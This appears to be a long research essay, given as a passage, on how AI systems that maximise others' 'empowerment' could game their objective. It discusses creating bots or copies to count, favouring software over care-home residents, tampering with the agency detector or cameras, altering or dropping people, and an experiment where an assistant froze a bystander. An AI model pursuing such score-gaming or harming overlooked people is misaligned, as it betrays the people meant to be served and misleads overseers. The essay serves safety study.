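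One of Cannell's suggestions could allow fake agents that have no bodies. He wonders whether the true agents are "distributed software minds" that run across several brains, rather than the brains themselves, so that someone reading his post is partly simulating him. He offered this to explain altruism and did not discuss its implications for a detector. But if a detector were built on this view, it might count the AI's internal model of a resident as an agent, or as part of the resident herself. The AI could then score well by giving the simulated resident an enormous range of choices, without helping the real one get out of bed.

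### Copies of people

An uploaded person, a human mind that runs on a computer instead of in a brain, is a more contested case. Cannell opens his post with the hope of becoming a mind that doesn't depend on biology and perhaps one day splitting and merging. He expects a truly altruistic AI to support uploading and to expand what uploads can do, and he thinks a selfish AI probably would not.

The AI copies an upload much as it copies a bot, by running the program again. This is spoofing if the designers didn't mean to serve each copy. The copies are then trivial agents, or fake ones if they fail the designers' definition of an agent. If the designers did mean to serve each copy, a million copies of one volunteer are a million beneficiaries. Copying also weakens Cannell's way of telling the two AIs apart, because an AI that was merely lengthening its list would support uploading too if uploads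 were easier to multiply than people.

His commenters disagreed about whether brains use quantum computation. One thought they might, and so was unsure whether uploads would "fully and properly count" as people without special hardware. That commenter was therefore uncomfortable with political steps that would be hard to reverse. Another offered to bet at 1,000 to 1 that brains do no meaningful quantum computation, but later lowered the odds to between 5 and 10 to 1.

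Whether uploads are people matters because Cannell finds it plausible that a human-empowering AI would want people to upload and the biological population to shrink. He sees this as continuing a trend in richer and more educated societies. But if uploads were not people, the AI would be reducing the number of people it was meant to empower while the number of agents it counted grew.

### Favouring agents that are easy to empower

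The AI can raise its score without creating any agents if its list already includes some that are easier to empower than people. The care home has forty residents, some of whom can't leave their beds, but it also has a program that orders supplies and a company that owns the building. If the detector lists them all, an hour spent giving the program a better connection or the company a new line of credit may add more to the score than an hour spent helping someone walk again. Because the score gives residents no priority, the AI would then spend its time on the program and the company.

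Software can score especially well under the simplest measure. Cannell points out that some bit sequences of reasonable length would, if sent over the internet today, give the sender control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Nobody can work out what those sequences are, but a naive calculation of channel capacity counts the money as already within reach. By that calculation, the AI could make the ordering program immensely powerful just by connecting it to the internet. Cannell answers that a practical estimator should count only what an agent could feasibly compute. This would exclude the cryptocurrency, but the program might still be easier to empower than a resident.

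Steven Byrnes, who later wrote *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, gave an example at the other extreme. He asked himself how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible, and had no idea. He took this as a reason to doubt that human-level AIs would have a robust concept of empowerment. He expected them to form theirs from everyday examples of humans empowering humans, with no clear way to extend it to strange futures. The example also suggests that being counted among the agents to empower may not help an agent much, because an AI could count the turtle and still spend everything on software.

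Giving an organisation more power can also leave people with less. If the company gains the right to move residents out at a week's notice, it has more options, but the residents have less control over where they live. The designers might have put the company on the list themselves, since many people would agree with Cannell that corporations are agents.

The AI could also favour another AI. An other-empowering AI doesn't count itself among the agents it empowers, but it may count a second AI with the same objective. Each could then give the other computing power and access to more systems, and both scores would rise. Cannell expects altruistic AIs to coordinate more easily than humans because they could share world models and perhaps prove to each other that their goals match. He presents this as an advantage, but it would also make this exchange easier if each AI counted the other.

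Favouring requires little beyond ordinary planning and control of a budget. It is also hard to notice, because it looks like normal management and some of the benefit may eventually reach people. The software works better and the company does well. An observer would have to check what the residents can now do to find out whether they have gained anything.

### Redefining who counts

The AI could alter the detector itself, for example by editing its own code or by influencing the examples its designers use to retrain it. Whether this raises its score depends on which detector produces the score. A planner that applies its current detector to predicted futures gains nothing directly from installing a laxer one later, because it still compares plans using the current one. It even has a reason to prevent the change, since a later version with a different list would pursue different plans. But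 an AI trained to make its detector report a high total does gain from a laxer one, which would report a higher total.

The AI could also change what reaches the detector. If the detector relies on cameras, the AI could move residents into a wing that has none, or show the cameras a film of people walking in a garden. The AI would need control over a few rooms but no access to its own code. Cannell prefers to measure empowerment by the predicted state of the world instead of by sensor readings. Basing the detector on the predicted state would also help, as long as the world model still represents the residents in the other wing. An observer who visited that wing would also notice the difference between the residents and the film.

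The AI might change the residents themselves, with drugs, persuasion or some future way of altering brains. This is harder to guard against because the change would be real, so even an accurate world model and detector would register it. The AI could make a resident stop meeting the definition of an agent, which raises the score under some aggregation rules, or make her easier to empower.

Byrnes described how people do something similar to one another. Learning that someone is helpless can be distressing. A carer can relieve this distress by helping, but she can also relieve it by not thinking about the person, or by dehumanising him so that he is no longer in the "circle of agents" she cares about. Byrnes did not see how to ensure that an AI trained to find helplessness unpleasant would reliably choose to help. He returned to the subject in *Social drives 1*, whose subtitle describes a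 path "from compassion to dehumanization".

Cannell replied that he had not claimed that training on a rough stand-in for human empowerment would produce the right motivation. In his design, the objective of empowering others is built in rather than learned. This partly answers Byrnes, because an AI with a fixed formula has no distress to escape. But Cannell also says that the AI must compute a robust objective from its learned world model. He accepts that pointing the objective at the right part of that model is a fundamental problem, though one that a selfish AI also faces.

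Charlie Steiner, another commenter, was concerned with people who stay on the list. He accepted that an AI might have to preserve a person's identity, but said that a maximiser would treat this as a constraint and search for the most powerful future object that would still "register" as the same person by whatever standard it used. If the standard were a resident's name, face and memories, the AI could change everything else about her. She might lose interest in painting and her grandchildren and spend all her time acquiring influence. Steiner compared this to rivers running into the same ocean, where nobody can tell which river the water came from.

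Cannell partly agreed. He said that without some way of preserving identity, such an AI would favor having people sacrifice constantly for the long term. He thought it might change how much they care about the future compared with the present, but would have no reason to change their long-term goals. Byrnes had raised a similar worry about an AI that brainwashes someone on Monday so that she accumulates more resources from Tuesday onwards. Cannell answered that it would be more effective for an AI more capable than humans to produce the wealth itself.

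This last reply depends on what is easier for the AI, which could change. Cannell himself expects that people's minds could eventually become the limit on their empowerment, and that the AI would then try to alter their minds. He thinks such changes would probably be in people's long-term interest. His reply to Steiner about long-term goals is stronger, because an AI that really increases a person's power has little need to replace her goals. But this reply assumes that the person who ends up with that power is still her, which Steiner questioned.

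Cannell's defence of preventing suicide also depends on deciding which version of a person to serve. He imagines that a cosmic ray gives a happy man called Bob a brain tumour that makes him suicidal, and argues that an AI should act on what Bob wanted before the tumour. Most people would probably agree, since Bob is ill and would presumably want a cure. But an AI that can decide which version of someone is the real one could also dismiss a healthy person's objections to being changed.

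Another commenter feared that an empowerment objective could leave people "half-preserved and horrifically mutilated" while an AI looked after parodies of them. Cannell replied that this would be a failure to recognise a person's future self, not a failure of optimising for empowerment. He called it a real issue for any AI, whatever its objective, and noted that people don't agree on it either, as the debate over uploading shows. In the care home, a resident might keep her name and face and become far more capable. An observer would probably have to ask people who had known her for years whether she was still the same person.

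## Why might simple agents raise the score more cheaply than people?

The care-home AI will build bots, or look after software before residents, only if this raises its score more than spending the same money and effort on residents would. The gain depends on how the estimator assigns bits to each agent and how the aggregation rule combines them, and bots can have an advantage in both.

### Control that nobody can use

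Channel capacity does not measure whether an agent can choose the outcome it wants. The encrypting box from the discussion of *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* is an example. Suppose the person in front of it has ten switches, with 1,024 possible settings, and the box links each setting to a different future for the universe. Her empowerment is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, the most that ten switches can provide. But she does not know which setting leads to which future, so her chance of getting a particular future she wants is 1 in 1,024.

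Labelling the switches would give her real control without changing the channel capacity. The AI would have to work out what each setting does and explain it to her in terms she understands, but none of this work would raise its score.

The commenter who proposed the box added that the box can score higher than an arrangement she would prefer. She might want other people to have power too, worry that power would corrupt her, or not want to be able to destroy the sun by accident. Acting on any of these concerns would reduce her channel capacity.

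A bot in front of the same box would also have 10 bits, even if it flipped the switches at random forever. A comment on the post suggested that a version for human-level agents would probably have to consider how well each agent can plan. Such a measure should stop the AI from scoring well by giving people useless control, but it may also widen the gap between people and bots.

### A measure that allows for human mistakes

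Heitzig and Potham built human limits into the measure of power they proposed in 2025. For every goal a person might have, the AI estimates C, the probability that she would attain it if she tried, given what she knows, how often she makes mistakes and how other people behave. Her power in bits is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over all her possible goals. The parameter ζ (zeta) sets how much the measure favours reliable success. If she can choose between two certain outcomes, the sum is 2 and she has 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes, there are four goals that she can reach half the time. With ζ = 1, the sum would again be 2. With ζ = 2 it is 4 × ¼ = 1, so she has 0 bits.

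This measure works well for the encrypting box. Each of the 1,024 futures is a possible goal, and she attains it with probability 1/1,024 whatever she does. With ζ = 2, her power is log₂(1,024 × 1/1,024²), or −10 bits. If someone labelled the switches and she never made a mistake, her power would be +10 bits. In general, someone who fully controls which of k outcomes occurs has log₂ k bits of power, and someone who faces k equally likely outcomes and can't influence them has −log₂ k. Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2 in their 2026 paper partly because of this symmetry.

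The protection depends on how the AI models her behavior. If the AI wrongly assumed she could break the cipher, it would score her at +10 bits. A bot with the decryption key would actually have +10 bits, because it could reliably produce whichever future someone set as its target. The new measure therefore stops the AI from scoring well by giving people control they can't use, but the AI can still score well by giving control to software that can use it.

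### The best menu size

Mistakes enter through a second parameter, β (beta), which measures rationality. The person chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to β times the action's value. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she becomes more and more certain to choose the best action. Suppose she has a menu of k actions, each of which attains a different goal. The right action for her current goal has value 1 and the others have value 0, so she picks the right one with probability

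p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

and her power is log₂(k p^ζ). A longer menu contains more goals but also gives her more ways to go wrong. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best menu size:

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

Heitzig and Potham present this as an advantage over channel capacity. An AI that maximised channel capacity would give people as many options as possible, whereas theirs would stop adding options before it overwhelmed people. The table uses their formulas with ζ = 2 and three values of β chosen for illustration.

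| β | Best menu size | Chance of picking the right action | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 6 | 60% | 1.1 bits |
| 5 | about 147 | 50% | 5.2 bits |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 50% | 12.4 bits |

If the first row describes a person and the last a reliable bot, the bot has 11 bits more from a single choice. The difference is larger if both get the same long menu. With 1,000 options, the bot picks correctly 96% of the time and has 9.8 bits. The person picks correctly less than 1% of the time and has −4.2 bits, so she would score higher with no choice. Heitzig and Potham count only humans, so these comparisons are not their results. The comparisons show what could happen if a detector misclassified a bot as human.

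People are sometimes more reliable than the first row suggests. Someone ordering lunch, for example, rarely picks the wrong dish. Heitzig and Potham let β vary with the situation, and they point out that this gives the AI a reason to create situations in which people choose well. For a resident, that might mean better sleep, clearer information or a quieter room. With ζ = 2, each extra unit of β adds about 1.4 bits once β exceeds about 3. A resident might need weeks of help to gain one unit, but the AI could give a bot the same gain by changing one number in its code.

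### What a bit costs

A simple program doesn't always score well on this measure. The lamp program from Kenton and colleagues' test has two buttons and can produce two outcomes, so its channel capacity is 1 bit. But because it always tries to light the lamp, it attains that outcome with certainty and never attains the other, so Heitzig and Potham's formula gives it log₂ 1, or 0 bits. The same goes for any program with a single fixed purpose.

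The AI can get around this by writing a bot that reads its target from a settings file. The bot can pursue as many goals as the file can specify, and if it reliably reaches each one, it gets the full score. It is still a very simple program, and nobody benefits when it reaches its target.

Heitzig and Potham's example of an AI that asks for confirmation shows how much more work a person may require than a simple bot. A woman wants the AI to do either A or B, but she gives the wrong instruction 10% of the time. Each step of delay multiplies the value of success by 0.99. With ζ = 2, their formula gives her 0.67 bits of power if the AI obeys at once. If the AI asks her to confirm, she catches most of her mistakes and has 0.89 bits. Further questions would lose more through delay than they gained by catching mistakes. A bot that never makes mistakes would have 0.97 bits without any help.

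Slowness lowers a person's score too. If a resident needs 100 steps to do anything, the same discount takes 2.9 bits off her power compared with doing it at once. Software can often finish within a step. Other people can also lower her score, because the AI averages over what they might want when it estimates her chances. If conflicts with other residents halve her chance of attaining each goal, she loses 2 bits, while a bot alone in a simulated world has no such conflicts.

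The list of goals could also favor simple agents. In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham warn that some goals come in many more variations than others, which could distort the measure or allow someone to manipulate it. "Have a cup of tea" might count as one goal, while setting a memory cell to any number from 1 to 1,000 might count as a thousand. They suggest treating every state in the world model as a possible goal, which removes the need for a separate list. But the score then depends on how finely the model divides up the world, and a model that tracks every memory cell on a server has an enormous number of states.

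Power over unrelated matters adds up under this measure, so every independent two-way switch that a reliable bot controls adds a full bit. In a simulated world, a switch takes almost no memory. The AI could also raise residents' scores by putting a panel of ten coloured lamps beside each bed. At β = 2, each lamp would add 0.63 bits and the whole panel 6.3, far more than a resident gets from the best single menu. The detector is right to count the resident, since she is someone the designers meant to serve, but the measure doesn't distinguish lamps from things she cares about. The AI can't keep adding lamps forever, because there are only forty residents and each has limited time and attention, but it can add simulated switches and bots until it runs out of computing power.

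### Combining people's scores

Whether the AI gains from adding bots depends on how the objective combines agents' scores. Cannell's idea of treating humanity as one coordinated agent would behave much like a sum, because the channel capacities of agents that act separately on separate things add up. Any one person makes little difference to a total over so many people. Cannell wrote that an AI empowering all of humanity might accept some suicide for this reason.

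Heitzig and Potham chose their rule to avoid this disregard for individuals. Their 2026 paper derives it from conditions that they think a fair score should meet:

1. The score depends only on individuals' power, treats everyone alike and rises when anyone gains power. People whose power is the same in two situations don't affect which one ranks higher. By a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, the score must then have the form F(Σ f(I)), where F and f are increasing functions.
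2. Adding an "all powerful" person leaves the score unchanged. This means that f(I) approaches 0 as I grows without limit. Since f is increasing, it must be negative for everyone whose power is finite.
3. If delays reduce everyone's chances by the same factor, everyone loses the same number of bits, and this must not change the ranking of two situations. Only three shapes of f satisfy this: a straight line, a growing exponential, and −2^(−ξI), which rises towards zero.
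4. Transferring power from a stronger person to a weaker one, without reversing their order, raises the score. Only −2^(−ξI) satisfies this.
5. For a single person, power over two unrelated matters adds up, which makes F a logarithm.

The result is the rule introduced earlier:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The 2025 paper uses a different formula that ranks situations at any one moment in the same way.

One can think of 2^(−ξI) as a person's shortfall from unlimited power. With ξ = 1, the shortfall is 1 for someone with 0 bits, ½ for 1 bit, ¼ for 2 bits and about 1/1,000 for 10 bits. The score rises as the total shortfall falls, so moving someone from 0 bits to 1 raises the score far more than moving someone else from 9 bits to 10.

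### When the list changes

Of the five conditions, only the one about the all-powerful person concerns adding people. Heitzig and Potham use it to determine the shape of f, but they don't discuss what it implies if a detector decides who is on the list. Everyone whose power is finite has some shortfall, so adding any such person to the list lowers the score and removing one raises it.

The next table compares their rule (with ξ = 1) to three simpler ones. In the first example, repeated from earlier, a 10-bit bot joins two people with 2 bits each. In the second, the list starts with two people, who have 1 bit and 3 bits, and the detector stops counting the person with 1 bit.

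| Aggregation rule | Adding the bot | Dropping the weaker person |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 → 14 | 4 → 3 |
| Mean | 2 → 4.67 | 2 → 3 |
| Minimum | 2 → 2 | 1 → 3 |
| P | 1 → 0.997 | 0.68 → 3 |

All four rules reward the AI for creating agents, excluding people, or both. With a sum, the AI gains by creating agents and loses by excluding anyone who has positive power. With a mean, it can gain by creating agents with above-average power or excluding people with below-average power. With the minimum or P, it gains nothing by creating agents but gains a lot by excluding the person with the least power.

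A sum can also favour leaving people out if power can be negative. The person with 1,000 options had −4.2 bits, so dropping her from the list would raise the sum by 4.2 bits. The 2026 paper mostly avoids this by requiring that every state fulfil at least one possible goal, which keeps each person's power at 0 or above.

An empty list gets the highest possible score, because the total shortfall is 0 and P is infinite. A programmer would probably notice this and write a special rule for the empty case, but the AI would still gain from each person it removes while others remain on the list. A birth would also lower P. Adding a baby with 0 bits to two adults with 2 bits each lowers it from 1 to −0.58.

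An example from Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper shows how much depends on whether someone who loses her power is still counted. An AI can give a person a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. Having the pill gives her one more option, and so slightly more power. Awake, she can attain the equivalent of 100 goals, which amounts to 6.6 bits of power. In the coma she can attain only one, staying alive, which amounts to 0 bits. With the paper's parameters, the AI hands over the pill only if the chance that she takes it at any given step is below about one in a million.

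The AI is so cautious because the woman in the coma still counts. If two residents have 2 bits each, P = 1. If one of them falls into a permanent coma and stays on the list with 0 bits, P falls to −0.32. But a detector that requires agents to adapt may well stop recognising her as an agent, and the coma would instead raise P to 2.

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham consider combining each person's power over her lifetime before combining people. This doesn't remove the problem, because their lifetime formula adds up a person's shortfalls from moment to moment. If the AI stops counting her halfway through her life, the second half adds no shortfalls and her lifetime score goes up. Excluding her would stop raising her score only if the formula counted the missing moments as moments without power.

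### Bots that are already on the list

Under P, the AI gains nothing by creating bots, but a broad detector might list many existing programs as agents. Some would have very little power, and P directs the AI's help to the weakest agents on the list.

Suppose giving a resident one more bit costs 1 unit of money, and giving a bot one more bit costs 0.1 units. The resident and the bots start with 0 bits, and the AI has 10 units to spend. If the AI maximized the sum of their bits, it would spend everything on bots. The table shows the best way to divide the money under P with ξ = 1.

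| Bots on the list | Spent on the resident | Spent on the bots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

With one bot, P protects the resident well, because once the bot has a few bits, its remaining shortfall is so small that the AI does better by helping her. But each bot's first 3.3 bits reduce the shortfall more per unit of money than her first bit does, so the AI buys those bits before spending anything on her. For 100 bots this costs 33 units, and the AI has only 10, so she gets nothing. With a larger budget, the AI would eventually help her, whereas an AI that maximised the sum never would. P therefore delays help when the list includes many weak bots, and a long enough delay is as bad as a refusal for someone with urgent needs.

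Heitzig and Potham study a similar division of resources between two people who gain the same power from the same resources. Their AI gives each person half if power grows in proportion to resources or more slowly, but gives everything to one of them if power grows as the square of the resources. They don't consider recipients who need different amounts of resources to gain the same power. Bots and people probably differ in this more than any two people do.

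A few bots could also weaken the rule's protection of a person's last remaining choice. Heitzig and Potham prove that, with ξ = 1, empowering one other person who has 1 bit can never make up for taking someone from 1 bit to 0, but empowering two others can be enough. If the list contains a resident and two bots with 1 bit each, the AI can take away the resident's last choice, raise both bots to 10 bits and still improve P from −0.58 to about 0. Their result implies that protecting her against k others requires ξ to be at least log₂(k + 1), which is about 10 for a thousand bots and 20 for a million. But as ξ grows, the weakest person on the list comes to determine almost the whole score. Raising ξ would therefore protect her better while she is on the list, but the AI would also gain more by removing her from it.

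### The parallel with population ethics

Philosophers have long known that these simple formulas give strange results when the population can change. On the total view in population ethics, the best population is the one with the greatest sum of welfare. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), pointed out that on this view a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members all live very well, which he called the Repugnant Conclusion. A sum of empowerment works the same way. If 4,001 bots have a tenth of a bit each, their total is 400.1 bits, slightly more than the 400 bits of forty residents with 10 bits each.

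The average view avoids that conclusion, but it implies that adding a happy person makes things worse if she is less happy than average. P is more extreme, since adding anyone makes things worse unless her power is unlimited. It resembles views on which only suffering or deprivation matters and no world is better than an empty one. Heitzig and Potham wanted a rule that would stop an AI from sacrificing the weak, and P does this well as long as the list stays the same. They didn't intend it as a view about how many people there should be.

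Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that some digital minds could turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans, for example because they would be cheap to run, quick to copy or easy to satisfy. This develops an older thought experiment about a "utility monster", a being that gets so much welfare from every resource that maximizing total welfare would mean giving it everything. Heitzig and Potham say their measure avoids such monsters because the chance of attaining a goal can't exceed 1. But this limits only what each goal can contribute, not how many goals an agent may have, so a bot with enough switches could still dominate a sum. Their aggregation rule prevents this, because under it even unlimited power can only reduce an agent's shortfall to zero.

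Shulman and Bostrom were concerned with minds that might have welfare. If such minds existed, leaving them out could be a serious wrong, so the designers might want them on the list. That reason doesn't apply to the bot with a settings file, because its high score shows only that it can reliably bring about many different results. Someone who accepts the total view can defend a very large population by saying that each life is good for the person living it, but this defense doesn't extend to the bot's bits.

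## Has this failure been observed in experiments?

This failure does not seem to have been observed, because no published experiment appears to have let an AI built to empower others create its own beneficiaries or change who counts as one. The literature is scattered, though, so such an experiment may exist. Several groups have built assistants that try to increase someone's power, and most of these assistants worked, but the researchers decided in advance whom to empower. The closest evidence is in *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), where an assistant increased one simulated person's power by blocking another's way.

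### Early assistants, 2020 to 2024

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) say in *AvE* that they were the first to use empowerment successfully to assist real people. They began with a simulation on a gridworld, a small board of square cells. A simulated person heads for a goal cell, but blocks too heavy for her to move are in the way. The assistant can move the blocks and sees where she is, but doesn't know her goal. It estimates her empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible futures and taking the logarithm of the number of different arrangements of blocks and person that result.

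For comparison, they tested assistants that guess the goal from the person's moves. The table gives results from 100 trials in which four blocks surrounded the person. The average number of steps leaves out failed trials.

| Assistant | Person reaches the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Empowers the person | 100% | 4.8 |
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Guesses among all cells | 50% | 2.3 |
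| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |

The guessing assistants failed when they moved a block onto the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and both stayed like that until time ran out. The empowering assistant was slower but always succeeded. This supports the basic argument for empowerment, at least for one known person in a small space, because the assistant helped her without knowing what she wanted.

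Du and colleagues then recruited 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's commands but could not see where the flags were. Its training reward combined successful landings with a bonus for empowerment, based on how widely the lander's final positions varied over ten random sequences of thruster commands. Players landed 33% of the time with this copilot, compared with 17% with a copilot trained without the bonus. They also rated their control over the lander higher, at 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but this difference was not statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions asked.

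The bonus had a weight of only 0.001. If the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and just hover. The fault was in the measure, not in detection, since the copilot had the right beneficiary. The bonus depends on where the lander could go from its current state, whoever is steering, so a copilot that takes over the controls keeps the whole bonus while the player loses her influence. Like the care-home AI with its robot porter, the copilot gets credit for control that it exercises itself.

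Before recruiting people, Du and colleagues tested the copilots with simulated pilots, one of which never touched the controls. That pilot landed 9.7% of the time with the empowering copilot and 5.9% with the ordinary one. The empowering copilot received its bonus for the human's power even though no human was flying, because its design didn't check for one. The researchers had put the inactive pilot there themselves, so this wasn't spoofing.

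Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2022), used a simpler measure, the number of states another agent can reach, and tested their assistant in gridworlds and a game of tag. According to Yang and colleagues, the assistant learned to behave helpfully without any outside reward, but it could only move around, not change the layout. It also had no way to add agents.

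*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaced sampled futures with estimates from a neural network so that the method could handle larger problems. It also replaced channel capacity with "effective empowerment", which depends on the actions the person actually takes. Someone who has many options but always does the same thing in the same situation would therefore score 0, and a bot that picked its moves at random could score higher.

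The paper proves that effective empowerment sets a minimum for a person's average reward if the assistant looks far enough ahead, the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, and she can eventually reach any state. This gives some formal support to Cannell's claim that power serves almost any goal.

In the gridworld with two blocks, the new method did about as well as Du's. With more blocks, Du's did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The paper also used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In one cramped kitchen, the new assistant helped a program trained to imitate human players and achieved an average reward of 91, compared with 69 for a random assistant and 5 for Du's.

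*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* names "whom" to empower as a key consideration. It assumes a single human and remarks that this is equivalent to empowering all "exogenous" agents, meaning those other than the assistant. This is true only because the kitchen has one other agent. If the assistant could start a second cooking program, empowering everyone else would no longer mean empowering the person. The paper also warns that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might do so to raise its score. That could become a way to exclude people, but the experiments did not test it.

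### Experiments since 2025

Heitzig and Potham tested their 2025 objective in a gridworld where a locked door separates a simulated human from a green cell she wants to reach. The robot didn't know which cell she wanted, so it treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of her way. This task is harder than moving a block, because fetching the key doesn't help her until the robot has opened the door and left the doorway.

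The runs included only one human, so they did not test whether the aggregation rule protects the weakest people, as it is designed to do. They also could not have shown what happens when the number of people changes. Heitzig and Potham say it is crucial to test their approach with real people in large settings with many agents, and they ask for independent attempts to break it. Their 2026 paper is purely theoretical and leaves the empirical tests to a companion paper.

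*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write text and code. Its method, Empower, uses a language model to estimate how predictable each word was in something a person has already written. It then trains the assistant to supply the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5. The first three have a combined probability of 0.92 and all four have 0.37, so the assistant learns to write three words and stop.

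The reasoning is that predictable text gives the writer little power, because she would have written much the same text anyway. If the assistant handles the routine code, she can spend her time on the design decisions. The paper shows that, under certain assumptions, the method computes an approximate upper bound on the empowerment of a piece of text. The method doesn't need to find a beneficiary, because it takes this to be whoever wrote the training text. The same calculation would work on text written by a program.

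### A beneficiary chosen in advance

| Experiment | Beneficiary | Who or what played the part |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, gridworld | The trapped figure | A program that heads for its goal |
| Du and colleagues, Lunar Lander | The pilot | Several programs, then 20 people |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | One other agent | A program |
| *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* | The only other agent | Programs, one of which imitated human players |
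| Heitzig and Potham | The only human in the world model | A program that learns |
| *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* | The writer | Text that people had written earlier |

None of these systems had an agency detector. The researchers told each one which actions belonged to the beneficiary, or gave it data in which this was already settled. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* lists this among its main limitations, because a deployed assistant might have trouble observing a person's actions. The successes show that an assistant can often estimate and increase the power of someone it has been told to help, but they didn't test whether it could find that person itself.

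None of these assistants spoofed its objective, but that isn't reassuring either, because pushing blocks, firing thrusters or carrying onions could not change whose empowerment counted.

Most of the beneficiaries in the table are simple programs, so the experiments already show that an assistant with one of these objectives will serve a bot as readily as a person when someone makes a bot its beneficiary. These bots were not fake or trivial agents in the sense used here, because the researchers meant the assistants to serve them.

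### An assistant that harms a bystander

Yang and colleagues added a second simulated person. Their gridworlds contain a user, whom the assistant is meant to empower, and a bystander, whom its objective ignores. Each earns a reward for reaching a goal cell. Both can stand on the same goal at once, so they don't have to compete for it. The assistant doesn't know their goals.

The experiments trained assistants on four measures of the user's power: an estimate of empowerment that assumes the user moves at random, Du's measure, the number of states the user can reach, and the entropy of the user's final state (how hard that state is to predict). They also tested four sets of abilities. In the first, the assistant has a body and can push and pull boxes. In the second, it can only push them. In the third, it has no body and can move any box. In the fourth, it can also freeze the bystander for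 four steps.

Under all four measures and with all four sets of abilities, the bystander had less power than it did when the assistant acted at random. In the first gridworld, the user starts trapped. The assistant frees the user by pushing a box into a narrow hallway, which shuts the bystander in. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without pushing the box. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards but never did, because the bystander's power was not part of its score.

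In the gridworld with the freezing ability, the assistant froze the bystander more often as training went on. As the freezing increased, the user's power rose and the bystander's fell. The assistant received no reward for harming the bystander. The two simulated people cannot walk through each other, so freezing one probably made it easier for the other to move around.

Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first gridworld with different positions for the key and the goals. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant could not push the box there. All 110 versions had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, which limits how general the result is. The researchers designed the layout by hand, and they say the effect requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway only one figure can pass through at a time.

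A later version of the paper adds a proof that compares the trained assistant with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Suppose the trained assistant makes η more choices that raise the user's power by lowering the bystander's, and each lowers the bystander's by at least δ. If its other differences from the reference raise the bystander's power by at most ε, the bystander ends up with less power whenever ηδ is greater than ε. For example, six extra choices that each remove at least half a bit take away at least 3 bits, so a gain of at most 2 bits elsewhere cannot offset them. The proof does not show that an assistant will make such choices, so the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

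This result resembles favouring, the route by which the care-home AI helps a company at the residents' expense. In both cases, one party really gains power and another loses it, but the loss doesn't affect the score in a way that would make the AI stop. The result isn't spoofing, because the assistant raised its score by empowering the user its designers meant it to serve, rather than by changing what it counted as an agent.

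The experiment also shows what could happen to a person whom a detector overlooks. Like the resident who communicates by blinking, the bystander wasn't on the assistant's list. The assistant blocked the bystander's way and, when it could, froze him. An error in the list can therefore harm someone as well as deprive them of help. The experiment doesn't show whether an AI would cause such an error on purpose, because the assistant couldn't influence who was on the list.

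Yang and colleagues also tried having the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This worked better than the partial fix they had expected. In the 106 versions where the original assistant had done harm, the new one increased the bystander's power in 52% and had no significant effect in the other 48%. However, the user earned significantly less reward than before.

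That loss may be the best available measurement of how much an extra entry on the list harms the person the designers meant to serve. The loss may well be justified when the bystander is a second person. But the bystander in the experiment was a program that followed planned routes to its goal, and the assistant would have accepted the same loss for a bot that followed the same routes and mattered to nobody. Yang and colleagues add that this approach would be difficult with many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what actions each could take.

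### The missing experiment

An experiment on spoofing would need a person for the assistant to help, a learned agency detector and an action that creates bots. Most of the necessary tools already exist. Yang and colleagues have published code that estimates the power of anything with a set of actions and a position on the grid. They report that training one assistant takes about three minutes on a single graphics card, so a hundred runs would take about five hours, plus time for the detector.

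The experiment could start from Heitzig and Potham's locked door. At each step, the assistant can work on fetching the key and freeing the person, or it can place a bot in an empty cell. Its score is the total empowerment of everything the detector lists. Suppose each episode lasts 50 steps, the person has no empowerment while she is locked in, and anything that can move freely adds 2 bits per step. If freeing her takes ten steps, she adds 2 bits for each of the remaining 40, or 80 bits. If the assistant instead creates a bot at every step and has room for them all, it gets 2,450 bits. If there is room for only five bots, it gets the highest score by creating them before freeing her, so she waits five steps longer.

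If the detector counts the bots, this follows from arithmetic and needs no experiment. It is harder to predict whether a learned detector would count them, and whether the assistant would find the kinds of bot that the detector does count. The researchers could train the detector on recordings of people who plan their routes, along with blocks, drifting objects and a few simple bots labelled as non-agents. They would then stop training it and let the assistant choose how each new bot moves. Some of the options would not appear in the training examples, such as replaying a recorded route or learning by trial and error which cell lights a lamp. The experiment would also show whether the detector counts fake agents, such as the bot that replays a route, or trivial ones, such as the bot that learns.

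The researchers would also record the person's own power, without showing it to the assistant. As a control, they would train other assistants with a fixed list that contains only the person. If those assistants didn't free her either, the task would be too hard for the experiment to test detection.

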